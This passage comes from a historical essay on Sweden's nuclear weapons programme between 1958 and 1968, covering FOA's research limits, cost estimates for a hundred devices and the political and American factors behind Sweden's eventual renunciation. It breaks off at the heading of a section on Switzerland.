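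Its members also accepted that nobody could draw a clear line between research on protection and research on design. They recommended defining protection more broadly, with government guidelines and a procedure for doubtful cases. These cases would formally go to the King, but in practice to the government. The members still ruled out research aimed directly at making weapons.

### The directive of 1960

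On the Supreme Commander's instructions, FOA requested an additional 5.6 million kronor for the fiscal year 1960/61 to prepare basic information for the design of a nuclear device, so that a future decision would have a firmer basis. The defence minister, Sven Andersson, refused because the work would conflict with the 1958 decision, but he also called the existing research too narrow and promised a wider programme.

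The government set out the new rules in a directive of 5 May 1960. FOA was to study the effects of different nuclear weapons, the conditions for using them in battle, and ways to protect soldiers and civilians. The directive also prohibited research meant to produce "basic technical and economic information" for making and testing nuclear weapons. The 1958 bill had excluded work aimed directly at design, and the directive extended that ban to estimates of what manufacture would require and cost.

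### Larsson, Forssberg and Jonter

In *History of the Swedish Atom Bomb*, a report for the technical magazine *Ny Teknik*, the journalist Larsson (1985) accused FOA of having ignored these limits. He drew on formerly secret documents and hundreds of interviews to describe a weapons programme that a few technicians, officers and politicians around Erlander had hidden from parliament and the public. According to Jonter's summary, Larsson alleged that this group had secretly financed plutonium production, design research and the manufacture of components, and that by 1965 Sweden was only six months from completing a bomb.

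Anders Thunborg, then defence minister, appointed Olof Forssberg, his ministry's senior legal expert, to investigate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sweden Launches Probe of Nuclear Weapons Report*. Forssberg had full access to FOA's archive, and his 1987 report rejected Larsson's account on almost every point. He found that FOA had followed the government's rules and that the government had kept parliament informed. In his reading, the 1958 decision prohibited only research aimed at weapon design itself, so FOA could do protection research even if the results might also help someone build a weapon. But he acknowledged that preserving Sweden's freedom to make nuclear weapons had been an important secondary motive until 1968.

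Larsson's claim about six months is the weakest part of his case. The official registers show that FOA used about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in all its work, and never more than half a kilogram at once, while a single bomb needed about 6 kilograms. Sweden also had no reprocessing plant, and in 1965 its military planners expected production to start five and a half years after a decision. Larsson's charge of secrecy is stronger, because few people knew in detail what FOA was doing. However, parliament's standing committee on defence had the right to see the secret information. Most members of parliament never looked into it.

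Jonter thinks Larsson exaggerated, since parliament had never banned every preparation for a bomb, but he concludes that FOA exceeded its limits on a few occasions. In his later work he says that protection research was in practice a cover for technical preparations. Anders Fröman, a former FOA researcher who helped Jonter get the files declassified, disagreed with his analysis of protection research.

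### The plutonium studies of 1960

Jonter's main example is a series of studies that FOA ordered from AE in September 1959. AE was to compare the civilian programme's reactors, adapted to produce both energy and weapons plutonium, with a reactor built only for weapons. The plutonium had to come from Swedish uranium and heavy water that was not subject to inspection, and the planned output was 40 kilograms a year.

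AE's engineers again found that the reactor built only for weapons would be cheaper. If operators changed the fuel in a heating reactor often enough to obtain weapons plutonium, its heat would cost more than heat from oil. In a further report, the engineers put the cost of producing weapons plutonium 25 to 30 per cent above their July 1958 estimate, mainly because reactors had become more expensive. Haeffner, AE's head of chemistry, outlined a plutonium factory. Planning a pilot project would take 30 chemists and technicians nine months, and the factory itself would take 90 people two and a half years.

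These were clearly technical and economic estimates for manufacture. Whether FOA broke the rules by obtaining them depends partly on the dates, which come from Jonter's study of AE.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1958 | Parliament approves only protection research |
| September 1959 | FOA orders the plutonium studies |
| 28 April 1960 | AE completes its comparison of reactors |
| 5 May 1960 | Government issues the directive |
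| 20 June 1960 | Haeffner completes his outline of a plutonium factory |
| 17 November 1960 | AE adds new cost calculations for a heating reactor |
| 13 April 1961 | FOA extends the order to the planned Marviken reactor |

FOA could defend the 1959 order under the rules then in force, because a study of reactors is not a weapon design. Jonter accepts that knowing how an enemy might make plutonium could help with protection, but he doubts that anyone needed to know the costs for that purpose. He treats the order, and the results AE delivered in spring 1960, as a breach of the directive. But the April report could not have breached the directive, because AE finished it a week before the directive existed. Haeffner's report came after the directive but before July, when the fiscal year covered by the directive began. The November calculations are harder to excuse. The April 1961 order is the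 clearest breach, because FOA commissioned new work on weapons plutonium while the ban was in force.

The evidence for the details is also partly second-hand, because AE's reactor reports were still secret when Jonter wrote and he relied on Forssberg's background material for their contents.

Jonter convincingly rejects two possible defences of FOA, because they would leave the ban with almost no practical effect, since any forbidden study could go ahead if the Supreme Commander asked for it. The first defence is that the directive bound the institute and not the Supreme Commander, who wanted the figures, so FOA was merely passing on his request. The second is that FOA's researchers were doing a separate task, and not protection research, when they answered him. Jonter also thinks that Andersson, who was deeply involved in defence planning, must have known what was going on.

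### Deciding without new estimates

The government had made its own policy hard to carry out. Erlander had asked for time partly because he thought ministers knew too little, and his committee expected a decision during the 1960s. Parliament needed to know what nuclear weapons would cost and when they would be ready before it could sensibly compare them with aircraft or tanks. But the directive forbade FOA to do the research that would have answered those questions. Jonter describes an inherent contradiction between FOA's duty to prepare a decision and its duty to stay within protection research.

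A reasonable argument for the ban was that estimating the cost of a weapon in detail means choosing a reactor, a fuel and a rough design, and each choice brings the weapon closer. Opponents of the weapon could fear that a complete plan would create pressure to carry it out.

But older estimates soon became misleading. AE's July 1958 estimate of production cost was about a fifth too low two years later. In 1954 Rydberg and Mogensen estimated that a plutonium separation plant would cost 22.8 million kronor. In October 1960 AE's managers discussed one that would cost 60 million, though it was to handle civilian as well as military fuel.

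The participants in that October's discussion also disagreed over who would pay. Harry Brynielsson, AE's managing director, questioned whether his company should bear the whole 60 million. Magnusson replied that the armed forces were unlikely to pay it either, although FOA might finance a pilot project. Brynielsson also saw no civilian need for a Swedish heavy-water plant, because Sweden could import heavy water for peaceful use from the United States at much lower cost. AE was therefore less willing to pay such costs than Magnusson had assumed in his 1955 argument.

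The ban lasted two fiscal years. From 1962/63 the government left it out of FOA's instructions, for reasons that remain unknown. Forssberg thought the ban had been stricter than parliament's 1958 decision and fitted poorly with freedom of action. Jonter doubts that it was stricter, because if the 1958 decision had allowed more research than the ban did, the party committee and Andersson would have had little reason to call for broader research. He suspects ministers needed the estimates but did not want to risk asking parliament for permission while public opposition to the bomb was growing.

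## The price of a hundred Swedish weapons, 1961–1965

While the ban on FOA's estimates was in force, the Supreme Commander's staff made their own. In May 1961 a working party finished a draft called *Svenska kärnstridsmedel* ("Swedish nuclear armaments"), meant as a basis for briefing politicians and possibly for a public paper. A month later a "nuclear device group" was appointed to give the Supreme Commander better information for his 1962 defence plan. Its report of February 1962 was the most thorough study Sweden had made, covering strategy, tactics and the effects of nuclear war as well as design and cost. FOA was closely involved but did not write it.

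### From Ågesta to Marviken

The working party of 1961 believed that Swedish researchers already knew enough to build a crude device if they had the plutonium. It preferred to get the plutonium from Ågesta, a heating reactor near Stockholm. According to Jonter, it calculated that changing the fuel twice as often as usual would yield 18 to 20 kilograms of plutonium a year from 1963, enough for two devices. It expected a reactor built only for weapons to be far too expensive. Marviken, the large power reactor that AE planned to start in 1967, looked no cheaper, and the supplier of its heavy water would probably impose restrictions.

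Ågesta had a similar problem. AE had bought 26 tons of American heavy water in 1957 without specific limits on its use, but making weapons with it would have violated Sweden's 1956 nuclear agreement with the United States. The working party therefore wanted to replace it with heavy water from Norway or another source that did not require inspections. Sweden would also need a reprocessing plant, which would take four years to build. AE had good reason to wait for experience from a European plant under construction in Belgium. If it did, the Swedish plant could not open before 1968 or 1969.

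The nuclear device group rejected the Ågesta reactor because it would cost too much to run and produce too little plutonium. At two devices a year, a hundred weapons would have taken fifty years. Marviken was much larger. According to Jonter's *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden*, ASEA, the Swedish engineering company working on Marviken's design, reported in January 1962 that the reactor could produce up to 125 kilograms of weapons plutonium a year. At 6 kilograms per device, that would supply a hundred weapons in about five years.

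ASEA's figure came with the serious qualification that guaranteeing even 70 kilograms a year would require aluminium-clad fuel, and the reactor could not generate electricity while using it.

### Three programmes for a hundred devices

The group calculated the cost of three programmes, each with a different combination of reactor and carriers. The cost per device below is the total divided by a hundred.

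| Reactor | Carriers | Total (million kronor) | Per device (million kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built only for weapons plutonium | Attack aircraft | 1,115 | 11.2 |
| Marviken, aluminium-clad fuel | Missiles | 1,812 | 18.1 |
| Marviken, fuel clad in zircaloy (a zirconium alloy) | Attack aircraft, missiles and submarines | 1,988 | 19.9 |

The programmes in the table differ in both reactor and carrier, so the table cannot show how much more expensive Marviken was than a weapons-only reactor. The programme with missiles cost 697 million kronor more than the one with aircraft, and the missiles probably explain much of that gap. A year later the Swedish government (1963) estimated the cost of a redesigned and larger Marviken at about 372 million kronor, excluding some earlier spending, so the gap was nearly twice the cost of the whole reactor. Aircraft were a cheap way to carry the bombs because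 the air force already had the A 32 Lansen, which engineers could easily adapt, and the A 37 Viggen was due to enter production at the end of the decade. Saab was still only studying a ground-based missile, for which FOA had supplied the outside dimensions of a 50-kiloton device.

The choice of carrier also affected how much plutonium was needed. A designer could make a device smaller by using more plutonium and less natural uranium and explosive, so a hundred torpedo warheads might need more plutonium than a hundred aircraft bombs. The 1961 working party had allowed 9 or 10 kilograms per device, compared with the 6 that Magnusson gave in 1955. At the higher figure, Marviken would have needed about 14 years to supply the arsenal at its guaranteed output. The group admitted it could not describe the physics of the explosion in detail, though it thought it could predict roughly how a device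 of 5 to 50 kilotons would behave.

Some of the costs were also still changing. According to *Marvikenreaktorn*, a history from the Swedish radiation safety authority, the designers of the Marviken reactor changed their plans many times. AE's detailed study of a reprocessing plant at Sannäs, on the west coast, arrived in April 1962, two months too late for the group. It gave a starting cost of 116 million kronor and running costs of 21 million a year. If the group relied on the 60 million that AE's managers had discussed in 1960, its totals were too low by 56 million, or only 3 to 5 per cent.

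### The share of the defence budget

The group expected the programme to take 5 per cent of all defence spending if it ran from 1965 to 1975, or 2.7 per cent if it ran from 1964/65 to 1979/80. Jonter does not say which of the three totals these percentages refer to, but one can calculate the annual defence budget each total implies.

| Total cost (million kronor) | Annual budget if this is 5% over 10 years | Annual budget if this is 2.7% over 16 years |
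|---|---|---|
| 1,115 | 2,230 | 2,581 |
| 1,812 | 3,624 | 4,194 |
| 1,988 | 3,976 | 4,602 |

The actual budget was much larger than the first row implies. In a parliamentary motion on defence, *Motioner i Andra kammaren, nr 472 år 1962*, Hagberg (1962) gave the government's proposed military budget as 3,476 million kronor, or more than 3,800 million with civil defence, military pensions and some other items. The cheapest programme would have taken 5 per cent only if that budget had fallen by more than a third, so the percentages must refer to one of the Marviken programmes. The 1,812 million programme fits a budget that stayed near its 1962 level, and the 1,988 million programme fits one that grew a little.

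Hagberg also calculated that the budget had grown by an average of 210 million kronor a year since 1960. The most expensive programme would have cost about 200 million a year for ten years, so a single year's normal increase, kept in the budget for a decade, would have paid for it. If the budget had kept growing at that rate, the programme would have taken about 4 per cent of it. The version with a weapons-only reactor and aircraft would have taken 3.2 per cent of a budget frozen at 3,476 million.

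The ten-year timetable was ambitious, however. FOA's 1958 plan had aimed for a prototype in 1966, but delays in the civilian programme had pushed the first device back to 1972. That left about three years to make the other 99, and Marviken would have needed five even at its highest output. The group thought Sweden could cut the delay to two or three years by ordering inspection-free heavy water almost immediately, which would have made the ten-year plan more realistic. Without such an order, the longer programme was more plausible, because it allowed about eight years of production after 1972 at 75 kilograms of plutonium a year, close to what ASEA could guarantee. The 2.7 per cent is therefore probably the better guide to what Sweden would have paid each year, although the early years would have cost more than the average because of spending on reactors and plants.

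### What the weapons were worth

The group thought nuclear weapons would have significant military value, make Sweden better able to withstand threats, and considerably strengthen its position in negotiations. It conceded that the weapons would also bring "some unwanted risk", but concluded that the benefits outweighed it. It argued that, in the long run, a nation unwilling to take some risks in its security policy "has no option but subjugation".

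The group did not put a money value on any of these benefits. That would have been very hard, since the value depended on how likely an attack was and how far a hundred small weapons would deter it. But without such an estimate, the group could show only that Sweden could afford the programme. Whether the weapons were worth the money depended on what else 200 million kronor a year could do for the country's defence, so an officer who expected more from extra aircraft or tanks could accept every figure in the report and still oppose the bomb.

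The group avoided this comparison by assuming a larger budget. It concluded that the armed forces could pay for the nuclear programme without significant cuts to other weapons, but only if parliament granted the budgets that the Supreme Commander was proposing in his 1962 plan. With less money, they would have to cut something else, and the army, navy and air force were unlikely to agree on what.

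### Preparing for a decision without taking it

The group recommended "gradual acquisition", under which Sweden would postpone the final decision until it could add weapons to its forces fairly quickly. In the meantime, Sweden would do everything necessary to shorten the wait, including research on the plants it would have to build. None of this was to commit the government in advance. But the group wanted the government to lift the restrictions on research step by step, and it said permission to study pure design details was urgent.

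This explains why the group recommended Marviken, even though its own cheapest programme used a weapons-only reactor and a separate military programme would have been much faster. A reactor built only to make weapons plutonium would have required a decision at the start, whereas the state was going to build Marviken anyway. The group openly accepted that its approach might mean using the civilian programme more than was economical for acquiring weapons alone. Keeping the choice open meant that weapons would cost more and take longer if Sweden eventually decided to build them.

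The group also said that Sweden should stop all its preparations and destroy the plants if states reached an international agreement to ban nuclear weapons, and that the Swedish armed forces should have nuclear weapons for tactical use if such an agreement proved impossible. The Social Democratic committee of 1959 had likewise wanted to wait for international developments, but it had not said that Sweden should arm if they were disappointing. The group set no deadline for the superpowers to reach an agreement, however, so a government could keep postponing the decision.

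### The recalculations of 1963 and 1965

In 1963 military planners raised the estimate to 2,200 million kronor. Two years later, in a memorandum for the Supreme Commander's 1965 defence plan, they reduced it to 1,950 million, or 19.5 million for each of a hundred devices. This included carriers, testing and development.

The planners attributed the fall of 250 million kronor mainly to a change in accounting, so it does not show that nuclear weapons had become cheaper. The 1963 figure included interest and loan repayments, while the 1965 figure accounted for capital costs through depreciation. Interest could explain the whole difference, since at 4 per cent the interest on 1,950 million kronor comes to about 250 million in a little over three years.

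They had also changed the reactor. In 1963 they were still considering one for both civilian and military use, but by 1965 they had settled on one designed only to produce plutonium. AE had again recommended this in March 1964, after comparing reactors able to produce 80 or 160 kilograms a year. A supplement to the device group's report reached the same conclusion that September, partly because Marviken was now likely to run on imported enriched uranium. Even with this change, the 1965 estimate was 75 per cent higher than the 1,115 million that the group had given for a weapons-only reactor with aircraft. Some of the increase may come from different carriers, or from testing and development if the group had left these out.

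The planners also cut the expected time from decision to production from 7 years to 5.5. A decision in 1963 would have led to production in 1970, and a decision in 1965 would have led to production in late 1970 or early 1971. Two years of waiting had therefore delayed the earliest possible Swedish weapon by only about six months, which strongly supported the politicians who had argued since 1958 that Sweden would lose little time by postponing.

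The planners attributed the shorter wait to rapidly growing knowledge about nuclear energy. That is likely part of the reason, but the new reactor plan probably helped too, because the group had already said in 1962 that a purely military programme would be much quicker. If so, some of the time saved came from a choice Sweden could have made earlier, and waiting longer would not save that time again.

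### Fifty million kronor for a shorter wait

The military leadership did not ask for nuclear weapons in its 1965 defence plan. It accepted that the policy of freedom of action would continue, but complained that it was too vague for rational planning. The civilian nuclear programme no longer took military needs into account, so the armed forces would have to pay for their own preparations if they wanted to keep the option of building a weapon.

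At a meeting in May 1965, regional commanders considered a plan for preparatory work and stocks of raw materials at an estimated combined cost of 50 million kronor, less than 3 per cent of the estimate for the full programme. This was not yet a formal request to the government. FOA later applied for 6 million kronor for a revised research plan.

An earlier defence staff memorandum had counted 50 tons of inspection-free heavy water in Sweden and estimated that a weapons programme needed another 50. At the 1954 Norwegian price of a million kronor a ton, including all the missing heavy water in the stock would have used up the entire 50 million kronor. Either the commanders expected to pay less or they had a smaller stock in mind. Jonter reports no estimate of how many months the preparations would have saved, so it is impossible to tell whether they were worth 50 million kronor.

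### How far to trust "affordable"

Most of the people who called the programme affordable wanted Sweden to be able to carry it out, so they had a reason to keep the figures low. In July 1966 the State Department's intelligence bureau interpreted Supreme Commander Torsten Rapp's reported request for nuclear weapons funds as part of a pro-nuclear "propaganda campaign", according to the Wilson Center's summary of Hughes (1966), *Nuclear Weapons Question Continues to Plague Swedish Government*.

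On the military's own figures, Sweden did not have to give up nuclear weapons for lack of money, even if the estimates were much too low. If the most expensive programme of 1962 had cost twice as much as the group expected, it would have taken about 10 per cent of the defence budget for ten years. That would have forced painful choices between weapons, but Sweden was already spending well over 3,000 million kronor a year on defence and could have paid for it.

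## Why Sweden dropped the programme, 1960–1968

Erlander turned against Swedish nuclear weapons before the device group had finished estimating the cost of a hundred of them. According to Jonter's 2019 article, he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, in 1961 that acquiring them would make Sweden more vulnerable and reduce both national and international security. But he kept this view from the public, while his government continued to defend freedom of action and officers continued planning. Sweden took another seven years to rule the weapons out, and much of what happened in that time had little to do with Erlander's opinion of them.

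### Marviken's fuel

The device group's plan of February 1962 depended on the Marviken reactor running on Swedish natural uranium. At a later meeting with the Chief of the Defence Staff, officers learned that it would probably use enriched uranium instead, mainly because it was cheaper. That meant American fuel and inspection, so Sweden could no longer use Marviken to make plutonium for weapons.

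AE could have switched the reactor to natural uranium later. The officers expected this to cause delays and much higher costs, and they thought Sweden could hardly hide the change. Jonter, who describes the meeting in his 2001 study, suspects they had two other worries. The Americans could have complained that Sweden had misled them, which would have damaged a valuable partnership in nuclear energy. Swedish opponents of the bomb could have cited the switch as proof that FOA was doing more than protection research.

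Swedish officials had known for some years that American uranium was cheaper than their own, but they had not expected the price gap to become so wide. A weapons programme needed the independence that natural uranium and heavy water offered, but a company selling electricity had little reason to pay for it. By the mid-1960s Swedish engineers were turning to light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and enriched fuel. Sweden never built the full-scale heavy-water plant it had planned at Ljungaverk.

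Magnusson's 1955 argument about shared costs no longer held, because the armed forces would now need their own reactor, fuel supply and reprocessing plant. This may not have made a Swedish arsenal more expensive in total, since the device group's cheapest programme had used a weapons-only reactor. But the military lost Marviken's chief advantage, which was that preparations could continue without an open decision by parliament. Cheap American fuel therefore affected the weapons programme mainly by stopping Sweden from moving gradually towards a bomb, and less by making one unaffordable.

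### Rydberg's question to Seaborg

In January 1963 Rydberg asked Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, whether the United States was keeping enriched uranium cheap for tactical reasons. Seaborg said there was no political motive. He found it hard to understand why Sweden persisted with natural uranium and heavy water when uranium-235 cost so little, and he asked whether Sweden was planning to make nuclear weapons. Rydberg answered that Sweden had no weapons programme, but that its protection research produced knowledge that would be useful if it ever decided to acquire them. Seaborg said he understood, but that the United States took an extremely negative view of such a development.

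Seaborg had evidently noticed that Sweden's choice of reactor made more sense militarily than commercially. But his denial is weak evidence about the price, because an official carrying out such a policy would have had good reason to deny it.

In 2001 Jonter thought the low price was presumably part of American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but he left open whether it was a deliberate strategy. But in 2019 he described it as deliberate policy from the end of the 1950s. The low price brought more buyers under the American ban on weapons use and steered them towards light-water reactors, whose used fuel is harder to get weapons material from than that of heavy-water reactors.

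The ban was plainly meant to prevent proliferation, but the motive for the low price is less certain, because cheap fuel would also have helped American companies sell light-water reactors. The published text of the main American policy paper on Sweden from 1960 contains nothing about uranium prices, though censors have removed some lines, and by Jonter's dating the paper was written after the price cut. The motive made no difference to AE, because the fuel was cheap either way, but it matters for judging whether the United States was in effect paying Sweden to give up the bomb.

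### What the services stood to lose

The individual services could not count on the larger defence budget that the device group had assumed. According to Jonter's 2019 article, the army and navy expected the air force to receive most of the nuclear money. *Had There Been a War* (1994), the report of the Swedish government's Commission on Neutrality Policy, explains that the four largest parties had already agreed in 1958 to favour the air force, mainly at the navy's expense. Even air force officers began to doubt the nuclear programme, because it might force them to cut back or cancel a new fighter aircraft.

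The same 1958 agreement gave defence a real increase of 2.5 per cent a year, or about 87 million kronor in the first year on the proposed 1962 budget of 3,476 million. The most expensive of the device group's programmes would have cost about 200 million a year for a decade. Covering that would have taken more than two years' real growth, which the services planned to spend on other things.

Military thinking had also changed. The Kennedy administration was moving away from massive retaliation, the doctrine of answering an attack with large-scale nuclear destruction of the enemy's territory at the start of a war. Swedish planners came to expect that armies would use nuclear weapons on a smaller scale, as each situation required. A Swedish arsenal would therefore have fewer uses, though the military leadership still wanted to keep the option open.

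In *Atomic Bombast*, Cole (1996) makes the stronger claim that nuclear weapons were prohibitively expensive, because Sweden could not pay for a welfare state, strong conventional forces and a nuclear arsenal at the same time. If he means that Sweden could not afford the weapons, the Swedish estimates do not support him, since the device group put the programme at 5 per cent of defence spending or less. But he is right that Sweden had to choose. The Social Democrats would not cut welfare to pay for the bomb, so the money would have had to come out of conventional defence.

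Rivalry between the services helps explain why the military stopped demanding nuclear weapons in 1965, but not why the government also refused the much smaller sums that commanders wanted for preparations.

### American help without a promise

In April 1960, President Eisenhower approved the National Security Council's *Statement of U.S. Policy Toward Scandinavia (Denmark, Norway and Sweden)*. Under this policy, the United States would sell Sweden modern weapons systems, or license Sweden to produce them, once it had offered them to its NATO allies. It would not provide nuclear warheads and would discourage Sweden from making its own. American officials expected a Swedish nuclear programme without outside help to be slow and expensive, and thought it might divert money from modernising Sweden's armed forces, the most effective in Scandinavia.

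They also noted that a Swedish bomb might encourage Denmark and Norway to accept American-controlled warheads, which both countries were refusing, to Washington's regret. The United States opposed the bomb anyway. According to Jonter, it feared that many more countries would follow if a peaceful democracy like Sweden acquired nuclear weapons.

The passage on defending Sweden took longer to settle. Under the draft of March 1960, the United States was to be ready to defend Sweden against the Soviet bloc, if possible together with NATO countries. The council removed this sentence on 1 April. In November, Eisenhower approved a new version, under which the United States should be prepared to help "as part of a NATO or UN response" if the Soviet bloc attacked only Sweden. The council added that only the United States, not NATO, should base its planning on this. The passage did not mention nuclear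 weapons.

President Kennedy rescinded the whole paper in May 1962, less than eighteen months after Eisenhower approved the new wording. The Commission on Neutrality Policy found no sign of a later American policy paper on Scandinavia from the 1960s. By the time the Swedish government refused further preparations in 1966, the written basis for American help had been gone for more than three years.

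Jonter found no evidence that the United States ever told the Swedish government of its intentions. He thinks that Swedish commanders nevertheless sensed a change in the American attitude and concluded that American nuclear weapons now protected Sweden, which made it easier for them and the Conservatives to give up on a Swedish bomb. A defence committee appointed in 1965 used similar reasoning when it recommended that Sweden not acquire nuclear weapons. It argued that anyone planning to attack Sweden would have to expect a nuclear response, even though Sweden had no nuclear weapons. In its view, this placed Sweden under the nuclear umbrella in much the same way as its neighbours Denmark and Norway, although they had a treaty with the United States and Sweden did not.

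*Sweden Without the Bomb* (Cole 1994) treats this logic as astonishing. It is easier to defend if one considers what an attacker would think. The Soviet leadership could not be sure that the United States would stay out of a war over Sweden, whatever Washington had or had not promised. But Sweden could not count on the United States to join the war, and as a neutral country it had no way to demand a firmer commitment.

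The belief in Western help also predated the change of mind it is supposed to explain. Swedlund's 1954 plan, which called for Swedish nuclear weapons, already relied on Western strategic bombing. A memorandum for the defence committee of 1955 listed Western atomic strikes on ships gathering for an invasion as one possible form of help, but rated direct help in the opening phase of a major war as unlikely. Officers in the 1950s could therefore expect Western nuclear support and still want their own bombs to fight with until it arrived. Greater confidence in the Americans probably made it easier to drop a project that was threatening other military budgets, but it is unlikely to have been enough by itself.

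Sweden also depended on the United States for missiles. In the American fiscal year 1959 it bought 2,000 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles for $10.2 million, and that December it asked about buying or producing several other types, including the Hawk and Falcon. Jonter argues that this dependence gave Washington leverage over the nuclear question. The 1960 policy paper did not formally make sales conditional on Swedish restraint, and Jonter cites no American threat to stop deliveries, but Swedish officials could see the risk without one.

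### Opinion and the Social Democrats

Polls cited by Jonter show how far Swedish opinion moved.

| Swedish nuclear weapons | 1957 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| For | 40% | 17% |
| Against | 36% | 69% |
| Unsure | 24% | 14% |

Opposition grew by 33 percentage points, while the undecided group shrank by only 10. Most of the growth must therefore have come from supporters of the bomb turning against it, or from supporters becoming undecided while undecided people turned against it.

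Twenty-one well-known writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition in 1958 that led to the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons. The group sent prominent speakers to debates around the country. It barred communists from speaking for it or taking leading roles, so that its opponents could not use them to discredit it. Trade unions, churches and temperance movements also opposed the bomb. Between 1954 and 1959, Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the subject.

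The government also helped to change opinion. Sweden proposed a pause in nuclear testing in January 1957, the month it took a seat on the United Nations Security Council. Undén later put Alva Myrdal, a sociologist and diplomat, in charge of a disarmament programme, and under her leadership Sweden became an active member of the disarmament committee that began meeting in Geneva in 1962. Erlander, who had begun to doubt the case for nuclear weapons in 1957, stayed out of the public argument, which left the strongest critics of the weapons in his party free to campaign. The 1965 poll was therefore partly a result of his own ministers' work.

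Fear of a Soviet attack had also declined. In July 1966 the State Department's intelligence chief, Thomas Hughes, reported that the Swedish public saw less need for stronger defences than before. This change could have reduced support for the bomb even without a campaign against it.

Hughes thought party politics was the main reason for the government's delay. The Social Democrats' position in parliament was so shaky that a few defections could have brought the government down. Party leaders feared losing supporters to the Communist Party, which had moderated its policies under a new leader. They also remembered that some Social Democrats had left over nuclear weapons in the early 1960s and helped to found a splinter party. Even allowing a weapons programme to be planned was a serious risk for them.

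The government continued to hedge in public. When it signed the 1963 treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests, it declared that this did not bind Sweden on whether to acquire nuclear weapons. Burr points out in *Questions Pondered by State Department Intelligence in Recently Declassified Reports* that American analysts may not have known that Erlander had already decided against acquiring the weapons. By keeping the question open, he avoided a confrontation with the Conservatives and the military while opposition to the bomb grew.

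### The refusal of 1966

American and Swedish documents differ on what the Swedish military wanted in 1965. Hughes (1965), in *Swedish Military Chief Seeks Appropriation for Nuclear Weapons in Next Budget*, reported that Rapp had asked to include the cost of acquiring the weapons in the next defence budget. The Swedish documents Jonter used show that the military left nuclear weapons out of its 1965 plan and asked for preparations instead. The Swedish documents are the better evidence, because Hughes was reporting secondhand on a request made in another country.

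Late that autumn, the Chief of the Defence Staff asked FOA to draw up alternative research plans. He added that if the government and parliament rejected the proposed design work, they might have to consider whether to cut FOA's nuclear research or hold it at its current level. FOA's revised plan cost 6 million kronor. In the 1966 budget the government approved 3 million for other work instead, such as long-term defence planning and comparisons of different kinds of defence. The defence minister, Andersson, agreed that Sweden needed advanced research on nuclear weapons but rejected FOA's proposed direction. Parliament approved the budget.

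The government can hardly have refused because of the cost, since 6 million kronor was less than 0.2 per cent of even the 1962 defence budget. According to Hughes, the Swedish military claimed that a very modest sum for planning and research would cut the time needed to make fairly crude weapons from seven years to three or four. If this meant the preparations that commanders had priced at 50 million kronor in May 1965, each year saved would have cost about 13 to 17 million, or 20 to 33 million measured from the Swedish planners' own estimate of 5.5 years. That would have been a reasonable price for a government that still expected to need the bomb. But for Erlander's government, the burden of keeping the option open was more political than financial.

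Jonter considers the plans abandoned in practice from this point, because without the preparations Sweden could no longer build the weapons at a reasonable cost or in a reasonable time. AE's uranium works at Ranstad, which had begun trial operation in 1965, never produced uranium on the scale its planners had intended. The company also dropped its planned reprocessing plant, for which it had already bought land on the west coast. Jonter links both outcomes to the refusal, though cheap American uranium had already weakened the civilian case for both facilities.

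The refusal looked less final at the time. In July 1966 Hughes still expected the government to approve planning eventually if states failed to agree on effective controls and nuclear weapons continued to spread. He thought the government accepted the military's case on security grounds and was delaying mainly for political reasons. This is hard to reconcile with what Erlander had told Undén in 1961. Hughes may have mistaken the government's public caution for its real view, or ministers may have thought planning sensible even though they did not want the weapons. Either way, a later government could still have reversed the decision.

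### The treaty as a way out

Hughes also predicted that the Social Democratic leaders would eagerly sign any agreement that effectively restricted nuclear testing and production, as "a way out of their dilemma". A treaty would let them reject the bomb as part of an international bargain, without having to win an argument with the Swedish military about defence.

At a planning conference in March 1967, FOA prepared for tighter budgets and concluded that its earlier work to preserve freedom of action was out of date. Nuclear weapons fell from 26.5 per cent of its research in 1965/66 to 20 per cent in 1967/68. Also in March 1967, Denney (1967) judged in *Swedish Decision to Cut Military Spending Causes Defense Review* that planned defence cuts had made a Swedish bomb even less likely. The cuts came after the refusal of 1966, so they cannot have caused it, but they made it harder to reverse.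 Andersson still maintained that Sweden had freedom of action, although the government already seemed to be preparing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The government gave up that position in its 1968 defence bill, which stated that acquiring nuclear weapons was not in Sweden's interest. Parliament passed the bill, and the government signed the treaty on 19 August. In theory, Sweden could still have reversed the decision until it ratified the treaty in January 1970. According to Jonter, FOA and AE had by then assembled most of what they needed to make a weapon, but Sweden had no reprocessing plant and not enough heavy water, and engineers had not finished adapting its aircraft to carry the bombs.

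### Cost, Washington or domestic politics

Jonter attributes the decision to public opposition, the conflict between civilian nuclear power and freedom of action, and American policy. He adds that it is hard to imagine Sweden changing course without Erlander's skilful management. Cole also gives several causes but concludes that politics rather than a lack of technology ended the programme. He gives more weight than Jonter to the strategic danger. Soviet officials had warned Sweden that there was no such thing as a neutral nuclear deterrent, and Swedish leaders came to think that the bomb would make their country a more likely target in a war between the superpowers.

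The Japanese discussion paper *スウェーデンと原爆* ("Sweden and the Atomic Bomb") offers the further explanation that by the late 1960s Swedish leaders no longer saw nuclear weapons as protection but as a threat to international security and to Sweden's own survival. Erlander's remark to Undén fits this explanation well, but it fits Cole's argument equally well, because a leader could reach the same conclusion simply by asking where Soviet missiles would land.

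The order of events suggests that domestic politics and Erlander's own judgement mattered more than cost. He had changed his mind by 1961, before the device group reported and before the military dropped its demand for weapons. None of these accounts describes a leading politician who wanted the bomb until he learned what it would cost. The time estimates probably had more influence than the cost estimates. As long as planners reported that waiting would delay a weapon only a little, Erlander could postpone the decision without seeming to neglect the country's defence.

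The case that American policy was the main cause is weaker, but new evidence could strengthen it. The council settled its wording on helping Sweden in November 1960, and Erlander spoke to Undén the following year. If a document showed that someone in Washington had told Erlander about the wording, his change of mind would look much more like a response to American protection. The Commission on Neutrality Policy expected that newly opened foreign archives might change its findings, especially for the 1960s. On the evidence so far, American policy did more to weaken the supporters of a Swedish bomb than to persuade Erlander. Cheap uranium deprived them of a reactor they could share with the power industry, and the prospect of American help gave the officers among them less reason to fight for a Swedish bomb.

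## Switzerland's estimates, 1945–1963

Frick asked for a Swiss study of atomic weapons two days before the Swedish request to FOA. By the end of 1955, Sweden had estimated the cost of three programmes but had not made a decision. The Swiss government came out in favour of nuclear weapons in July 1958, more than five years before it received its first detailed estimate of their cost in November 1963.

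### A little uranium and a report without figures

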